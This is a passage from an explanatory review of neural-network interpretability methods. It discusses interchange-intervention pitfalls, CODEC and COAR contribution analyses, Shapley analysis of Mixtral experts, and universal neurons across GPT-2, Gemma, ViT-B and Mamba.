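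A rotation can only mix activations in fixed proportions. *Causal Abstraction* says this may be too restrictive for some networks and allows more complicated mappings. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues objected that causal abstraction becomes trivial if the mappings are unrestricted.

Consider again the hidden layer that copies x, y and z. Suppose someone claims that the layer has already worked out whether the total is odd or even. In this person's algorithm, P is 0 for an even total and 1 for an odd one, Q is half the total rounded down, and the output is 2Q + P. One can translate the layer's activations into P, Q, y and z, and translate them back with

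x = 2Q + P − y − z.

For the base (1, 2, 3), the total is 6, so P = 0 and Q = 3. For the source (4, 5, 6), the total is 15, so P = 1. Replacing the base's P with the source's gives P = 1 and Q = 3, which translates back into the activations (2, 2, 3). The network adds these and outputs 7, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also succeeds, so the accuracy is 100 per cent. But the layer only copies its inputs, and it is the translation that adds them up and determines whether the total is odd.

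A rotation could not do this, because no weighted sum of x, y and z switches between two values as the total goes from odd to even. Allowing only simple mappings therefore prevents this kind of false success, but researchers may then miss variables that a network stores in a complicated way. Probes raise the same dilemma, and Hewitt and Liang's remedy for probes suggests a similar test for mappings. Researchers can fit the same type of mapping to an algorithm that the network can't be using and see whether it scores just as well.

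An intervention on a single neuron or channel involves no learned mapping, so the objection doesn't apply to ordinary ablations. That is a good reason to prefer neurons when they work about as well as learned features.

### Causes with backups

Interchange interventions can miss a cause that has a backup, just as single ablation can. Suppose the adding network stores x + y in two places, and a later neuron passes on the larger value. For the base (1, 2, 3), replacing one copy with 9, the value from (4, 5, 6), gives 9 + 3 = 12, as predicted. Replacing that copy with 1, the value from (0, 1, 6), should give 1 + 3 = 4, but the other copy still holds 3, so the output stays 6.

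Over all pairs of inputs, swapping one copy gives the predicted output 53 per cent of the time, and swapping both gives it every time. Someone who tested only single locations might conclude that the network follows the algorithm roughly or not at all, when it follows it perfectly. Mueller made the general point in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that counterfactual tests tend to overlook causes when each of several would have been enough by itself.

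The remedy is to intervene on the backups together, which requires knowing which units they are. Contributions can help identify them because conductance assigns credit to both neurons of the OR gate. So a measure that isn't the effect of any single intervention may sometimes better identify which neurons are causes. A mode that groups two such neurons would suggest that they back each other up, which one could test by removing them separately and together.

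### States that no input produces

An intervention can also give the right output for the wrong reason. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the network's output is simply its input, x:

| Neuron | Activation | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| n₁ | x | 0 |
| n₂ | always 0 | 2 |
| n₃ | x | 1 |

Only n₃ affects the output in normal use. n₁ carries x but doesn't affect the output, and n₂ would affect the output if it were active but never is. Suppose a researcher thinks the network stores x in the sum n₁ + n₂, and tests this by replacing the sum with its value on another input while leaving the difference n₁ − n₂ unchanged.

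Let x be 1 on the base and 5 on the source. The swap raises n₁ + n₂ from 1 to 5 and leaves n₁ − n₂ at 1, so n₁ = 3 and n₂ = 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as for the source. The test succeeds on every pair of inputs, even though the swap never changes n₃. Instead, the swap uses information from n₁, which the network ignores, to activate n₂, which is normally inactive.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). In a reply, Wu and colleagues argued that the definition was too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions. Both sides agree that the intervention changes the output, but they disagree about when that change is evidence of how the network normally works. In 2025, Grant and colleagues raised the wider problem of interventions that create unnatural activations.

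Pushing n₂ from 0 to 1 reliably adds 2 to the output, so n₂ is useful for steering the network. But n₂ is 0 on every input, so swapping its activation between inputs has no effect. *Causal Abstraction* concludes from cases like this that successful steering doesn't show how a network reasons, although an account that passes interchange tests does give some control over the network.

To check for such illusions, an experimenter can compare the activations after an intervention with those that real inputs produce. In the example, n₂ = 2 would stand out. The experimenter can also swap each neuron separately. Swapping only n₁ or only n₂ leaves the output unchanged, while swapping only n₃ gives the correct output of 5. In a large network, though, an unnatural combination may be hard to recognise when each activation is within its usual range.

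## Do the findings carry over from one architecture to another?

A causal account that passes every test on one network can still fail on another. Most of the evidence for contribution modes comes from ResNet-50, and most of the evidence for small neuron circuits comes from Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers who say that such findings generalise may mean that their method runs on another architecture, that the same regularity appears there, or that individual units in one network have counterparts in another. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For instance, one can calculate conductance for a network with random weights, and the contributions will still add up to the change in output even though the network has learned nothing.

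### Running the calculation on a larger model

Computing CODEC's contributions requires only a network with gradients, so it should work on almost any architecture. Melander and colleagues timed it on the language model Gemma-3n, using the entropy of the model's predictions as the output. The 10-step method took 8 seconds for 128 tokens, whichever layer they chose. The time rose slowly with the length of the text, and from this trend they project about 11 seconds for 4,096 tokens. The rise is probably slow because some steps, such as reading the model's weights from memory, take the same time for any length of text. The amount of arithmetic grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens, so the trend may not hold for very long texts.

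They measured only computing time. They didn't train an autoencoder on these contributions or remove any neurons, so the experiment shows that the calculation is feasible but not that Gemma-3n has contribution modes. At 8 seconds each, 50,000 short texts would still take more than four and a half days on the graphics processors they used.

A reasoning model, which writes out many steps before it answers, would be harder still to analyze. Gradients can trace a neuron's effect on the next token's logits, but the model then picks one token, and a gradient can't pass through that choice. A neuron may change the final answer by changing the wording of an early step, and the gradient would not capture that effect. One could hold the written steps fixed and explain only the answer, or intervene on the neuron early and have the model generate the rest many times. The second option takes far more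 computation.

### Treating tokens as image positions

Melander and colleagues ran all of CODEC on only one transformer, ViT-B, an image classifier with 12 blocks. Transformers have no convolutional channels whose contributions can be summed over an image, so for three types of layer the researchers treated each token as a position and each entry in a token's list of numbers as a channel, which they call a pseudo-channel.

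| Layer type | Where they measured it | Pseudo-channels |
|---|---|---|
| Token features | In the main stream, at the end of a block | 768 |
| MLP | Inside the MLP, after the nonlinear function | 3,072 |
| Attention | In the output of the attention heads, before the model mixes them | 768 |

The autoencoder settings came from ResNet-50 with little further tuning. However, the output was the probability of the top class instead of its logit, so a unit could contribute positively by lowering the scores of rival classes.

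As in ResNet-50, contributions were sparser than activations in all three types of ViT-B layer. Contributions became sparser from layer to layer in ResNet-50, but in ViT-B their sparsity fell at first and rose later. In the ViT-B MLPs, it came close to the maximum before dropping in the last layer.

They also asked whether the contributions were concentrated in a few attention heads, which many studies of circuits use as units. For each image, they added up the contributions within each of a layer's 12 heads and calculated how sparse the 12 totals were. They then repeated this with the same pseudo-channels sorted into 12 random groups. The real heads gave slightly sparser totals, but the difference was well within the variation between images. The pseudo-channels that matter for a classification are thus scattered across heads, and a study that treats each head as one unit would miss most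 of the sparsity. (Adding up a head's contributions can also hide a specialised head if its positive and negative contributions cancel.)

### Better at detecting a class, worse at controlling it

In ResNet-50, contribution modes matched classes better than activation modes did. In ViT-B, activation modes had the higher correlations for token features and attention, so someone choosing the method whose modes best match human categories would pick activations there.

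Contributions do better in the ablations. For each layer, Melander and colleagues ran six trials with 10 random target classes each. They found the mode that best matched each target, removed between 1 and 99 per cent of the pseudo-channels in order of their weight in the mode, and tested the network on 10 images of the target and 10 of another random class. They averaged the share of normal accuracy that each class kept over all the percentages, then subtracted the other class's average from the target's. If the target keeps 60 per cent on average and the other class keeps 80, the result is −0.2. A negative result means the target lost a larger share of its accuracy than the other class did.

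With token features, removing the pseudo-channels in contribution modes harmed the target class more than other classes, and the difference mostly grew towards the last layers. Removing those in activation modes did no better than chance in the early layers, and in the deeper half of the network it harmed other classes more than the target. The modes that best indicated a class therefore seemed to work against it, like unit C in the zebra network. Melander and colleagues compare these units to inhibitory neurons that carry information about a visual feature while suppressing the response to it.

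This is the clearest case in their work of activations and effects disagreeing, but some of the disagreement may come from how they summed over tokens. A standard ViT-B classifies an image from its CLS token alone, so the other tokens can't affect the output after the last block. Suppose an image has 196 ordinary tokens, and at the end of the last block a pseudo-channel is 0.5 on each of them and −3 on the CLS token. The activations add up to 98 − 3 = 95, so the pseudo-channel seems strongly active. But if its output weight for the class is 1, removing it raises the class's logit by 3. The contributions don't have this problem, because the gradient is zero for every token that can't affect the output. In earlier blocks the other tokens can still affect the output, so this explanation is weaker there.

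The autoencoder may have put activations at a further disadvantage. Its dictionary allows no negative weights, which suits ResNet-50 because a ReLU keeps activations at zero or above. Activations in a transformer's main stream, however, are often negative. If Melander and colleagues kept this rule for ViT-B, the activation modes could not represent those negative values. Repeating the comparison with the CLS token alone, and with negative weights allowed, would show how much of the reversal remains.

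### Why the effects were smaller

Ablations were less effective in ViT-B than in ResNet-50. Part of the reason is that removing an entire MLP or attention layer from one block lowers performance by only about 10 per cent, because the main stream carries information from earlier blocks around the missing layer. Even a perfect method for choosing MLP neurons could therefore reach a difference of only about −0.1 on average. Melander and colleagues compare their results with this limit:

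- In the MLPs, contribution modes and activation modes both came close to it at layer 10, and contribution modes did better in the layers just before. Both fell back to chance in the last layers, although they still matched classes well there.
- In the attention layers, contribution modes got about halfway to the limit in the last few layers. Activation modes stayed near chance throughout.

A small effect in an MLP therefore does not mean that the method chose the wrong neurons. It does limit what one can do with them, because if a whole MLP is nearly dispensable, removing neurons from that MLP alone cannot make ViT-B forget a class.

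The limit doesn't apply to token features, because removing all of them leaves later blocks with nothing to process. Token features are also the fairest comparison with ResNet-50's blocks, and the effects were weaker for token features too. Melander and colleagues suspect that summing over tokens doesn't suit a transformer. Unlike a convolutional layer, which has to treat every position alike, a vision transformer can use the same entry for different purposes at different positions, and the sum would then mix those purposes.

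The experiment used one vision transformer, and each trial tested only 100 target-class images in total. It supports the claim that choosing ablation targets by contribution works better than choosing them by activation, now in a second architecture. It does not support the idea that contribution modes are the better class detectors, a result that now looks specific to ResNet-50.

### Small neuron circuits in Gemma-2

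Arora and colleagues repeated their subject–verb agreement experiments on Google's Gemma-2 2B and 9B models. In the 2B model, circuits made of MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs with similar faithfulness and completeness. The pattern was similar in the 9B model. In both models, MLP activations performed about as well as features from sparse autoencoders.

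The replication also addressed the possible objection that the autoencoders behind the Llama result were too small for a fair comparison. For the 2B model, the researchers tried autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The larger one didn't produce noticeably smaller circuits, so at least in this range, autoencoder size doesn't explain why neurons do so well.

Small circuits in the neuron basis are therefore not unique to Llama. But the three models are similar, since all are transformers that predict text and have gated MLPs, in which each activation is the product of two numbers. The researchers also tested Gemma-2 only on the agreement task, with the same four sentence patterns, and didn't repeat the state-capital or addition experiments. They didn't check whether the neurons in the 2B circuit have counterparts in the 9B circuit.

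Arora and colleagues suggest that the gates may cause the sparsity by letting an MLP hold more features without making more neurons active at once. If so, the result should be weaker in models without gates, such as GPT-2. They also expect sparsity to be even greater in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLPs for each token. Both ideas are still guesses. A proper test would train models that differ only in their MLPs and compare the circuits.

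### Do contributions predict removals in other networks?

Shah and colleagues tested COAR on a wider range of architectures than any other method here. They checked whether its sum of component contributions, fitted to random ablations, also predicts the output under new ablations in networks other than ResNet-50. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and real outputs when they removed the same share of components as in the fitting.

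| Network | Task | Components | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | Small photographs | 3,072 neurons | 0.85 |
| ResNet-18 | Small photographs | 2,306 filters | 0.74 |
| Vision transformer | Small photographs | 31,728 neurons | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 0.65 |
| CLIP, a vision transformer | Household objects | 82,944 rows of weights | About 0.7 |
| GPT-2 | Next token in short stories | 64,512 rows of weights | 0.85 |
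| Phi-2 | Yes-or-no questions about a text | 55,552 blocks of 10 rows | 0.66 |

The formula explains 42 to 72 per cent of the variance (the square of the correlation), with no clear difference between convolutional networks and transformers. In ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, COAR also predicted the effects of the ablations much better than conductance or the sum of single ablations did. So the effects of removing a few per cent of a network's components are roughly additive in many kinds of network.

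One can't use the table to rank architectures, because the tests differ between them. For GPT-2, the output is an average over all the tokens in a story, which smooths out the effects on individual tokens, whereas for Phi-2 it is a single answer. The share of components removed also varies, from 10 per cent for ResNet-18 to 2.5 per cent for the language models, and the effect of removing fewer components tends to be easier to predict.

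The components also differ between architectures. A row of weights in a transformer computes one number, which may be an MLP neuron's activation, part of an attention head, or part of an MLP's output. ViT-B's 36,864 MLP neurons make up less than half of its 82,944 rows. COAR's success with transformers is therefore evidence about small pieces of a network in general, and only partly about neurons.

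Shah and colleagues also used the contributions to correct a transformer's errors. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with captions, and writing "taxi" on a picture of a household object can make it answer "taxi". Removing components chosen with COAR to correct such errors raised accuracy on images with artificially added words from 51 to 89 per cent, without lowering accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy also rose from 54 to 86 per cent on images with real written words, which they hadn't used to choose the components. Together with the edits to ResNet-50, these results show that removing chosen components can correct a specific behaviour in both architectures.

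### Experts and image generators

Shapley analysis can be applied to any part of a network that can be switched off. Dixit and colleagues used it on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts language model with eight experts in each of its 32 layers. Each expert is an entire feed-forward block with thousands of neurons, and a routing network decides which experts process each token. The analysis therefore can't isolate the contributions of individual neurons, but it can show whether a few units account for most of the output, as they did in the regularised digit classifiers.

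The researchers calculated each expert's contribution to doing arithmetic, identifying languages and naming the capitals of 20 countries. One expert in the first layer mattered for every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16 per cent from 87.8 per cent, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference. In the first six layers, the same experts tended to matter for all the tasks. In later layers, tasks of the same kind still relied on similar experts, but arithmetic, language and facts relied on different ones.

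They then removed experts according to their contributions to arithmetic and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Mixtral normally solves about 65 per cent of them. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least lowered accuracy by 14 per cent, and removing just one of the top experts lowered it by a similar amount. Without the top 40, the model solved none. The contributions therefore indicated which experts mattered on a task that the researchers hadn't used to calculate them.

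A few units therefore dominate in Mixtral as well, although perhaps for a different reason. Unlike an ordinary MLP neuron, an expert depends on a router, so its contribution reflects how many tokens the router sends it as well as what it does with them. If two experts are equally useful for each token they process, but one receives 50 per cent of the tokens and the other 1 per cent, the first will contribute about 50 times as much.

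The same task may depend on different layers in different language models. Mixtral and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers. In Mixtral, naming capitals depended most on the first and last layers, and the middle ones contributed very little. In Llama, the neurons that Arora and colleagues grouped as "say a capital" were in layers 17 to 23. The comparison is loose because the Llama questions required an extra step, from city to state, and because the Mixtral analysis covered whole experts and averaged them by layer.

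A network that generates faces reverses the order usually seen in image classifiers, where early layers respond to edges and textures and late ones to whole objects. Dixit and colleagues calculated how much each of its 1,987 filters contributed to every pixel of 32 faces. Filters in the first layer affected large facial features, while later ones affected edges and textures. This makes sense because a generator turns a compact code into pixels, whereas a classifier starts with pixels. In both networks, the layers closest to the image handle fine detail, so a rule about "early" and "late" layers would fail for one of them.

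### Neurons that recur when training is repeated

None of these experiments matched a unit in one network with a unit in another. The simplest place to look for such matches is among copies of one model trained from different random starting weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared every pair of neurons across five such GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens. It found that 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were "universal", meaning that they were consistently active on the same inputs as partner neurons in the other models. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation and fell into a few families.

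Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed such neurons through training in five copies of GPT-2 Small. They score each neuron by

excess correlation = highest correlation with a neuron in the other model − highest correlation with a unit in a scrambled copy of that model's layer.

The scrambled copy replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer, much as Bau and colleagues did with image channels. If a neuron's best match is 0.8 and its best match in the scrambled copy is 0.2, its score is 0.6. Nandan and colleagues call a neuron universal if its score exceeds 0.5. They compared one reference model with each of the other four separately, so a universal neuron needs a match in only one other model. The table shows the percentage of neurons that were universal at three points in training.

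| Training steps | Score above 0.4 | Score above 0.5 | Score above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The percentage of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on the cut-off, but it rises with training at every cut-off. Over 80 per cent of the universal neurons were still universal at the next point in training, and in the last two layers over 90 per cent were. The middle layers were less stable.

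Even when the percentage is low, the rest of each network may compute the same things. Suppose one model has a neuron for French text and another for legal text, while a second model has a neuron that adds the two together. If the two features are independent and vary equally, the French neuron's correlation with the sum is 0.71. Subtracting a scrambled match of 0.3 leaves a score of 0.41, so the neuron fails the test even though both models represent French. Comparing groups of neurons could find matches that a search for pairs misses, a limitation that Nandan and colleagues mention.

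### Matching by activation and matching by effect

Both studies of GPT-2 matched neurons by their activations. In the zebra network, units A and C have identical activations, but A raises the zebra logit and C lowers it. If A were in one model and C in another, the method would match them perfectly despite their opposite effects.

Nandan and colleagues then tested the neurons' effects by setting them to zero and measuring how far the predicted probabilities moved. Removing all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. They report that removing all the others changed very little, which would mean that GPT-2 can lose about 94 per cent of its MLP neurons and predict almost as before. That would be extraordinary, and it needs checking before anyone relies on it. However, they also call the non-universal neurons "control" neurons,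 so they may have removed only a smaller sample for comparison, which would make the result much less surprising.

Even if the result is right, it shows only that the matched neurons matter in each model. To test whether they also do the same thing, one could calculate each neuron's contribution to the correct next token on the same texts in both models, then correlate these contributions instead of the activations. The copies of GPT-2 share a vocabulary, so their outputs are directly comparable. A pair like A and C would have a correlation of −1 in this test.

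Gurnee and colleagues came closer to describing effects by looking for recurring patterns in the neurons' weights. They identified neurons that switch off attention heads, neurons that change the entropy of the predictions, and neurons that raise or lower the chance that the next token belongs to a particular set. The entropy neurons are the best evidence that a role defined by its effect can recur across models, because Stolfo and colleagues confirmed the role by ablation in GPT-2 and also found such neurons in other models, including LLaMA2 7B. However, nobody paired a specific neuron in GPT-2 with one in LLaMA2, so only the kind of neuron matches. Arora and colleagues likewise matched six clusters of Llama neurons to features from a Claude model only by role.

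### Transformers and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared transformers with Mamba, a state-space model. A transformer's attention can access every earlier token. Mamba instead processes the text in order and updates a fixed-size memory, called its state, which has to hold all its information about earlier tokens. The two architectures have no common set of layers to compare. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from both and found that most of the features were similar.

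The models in this comparison differ more than two copies of GPT-2 do, but the units compared are learned features instead of neurons. The similarity of the features is mainly evidence that the models represent similar things. It may also come partly from the autoencoders, which fit the same sort of sparse pattern to any data.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of circuits is more relevant to how the models produce their outputs. They examined induction circuits, which continue a pattern that has already occurred. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" appears again, the circuit predicts "Potter". They found that Mamba's induction circuits are structurally analogous to those of transformers, with one difference they call "Off-by-One". Mamba writes the information about a token into its state at the next token's position, which transformers don't do. An experimenter who copied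 activations at the position of "Harry" in both models could therefore find an effect only in the transformer and wrongly conclude that the two models continue the pattern differently.
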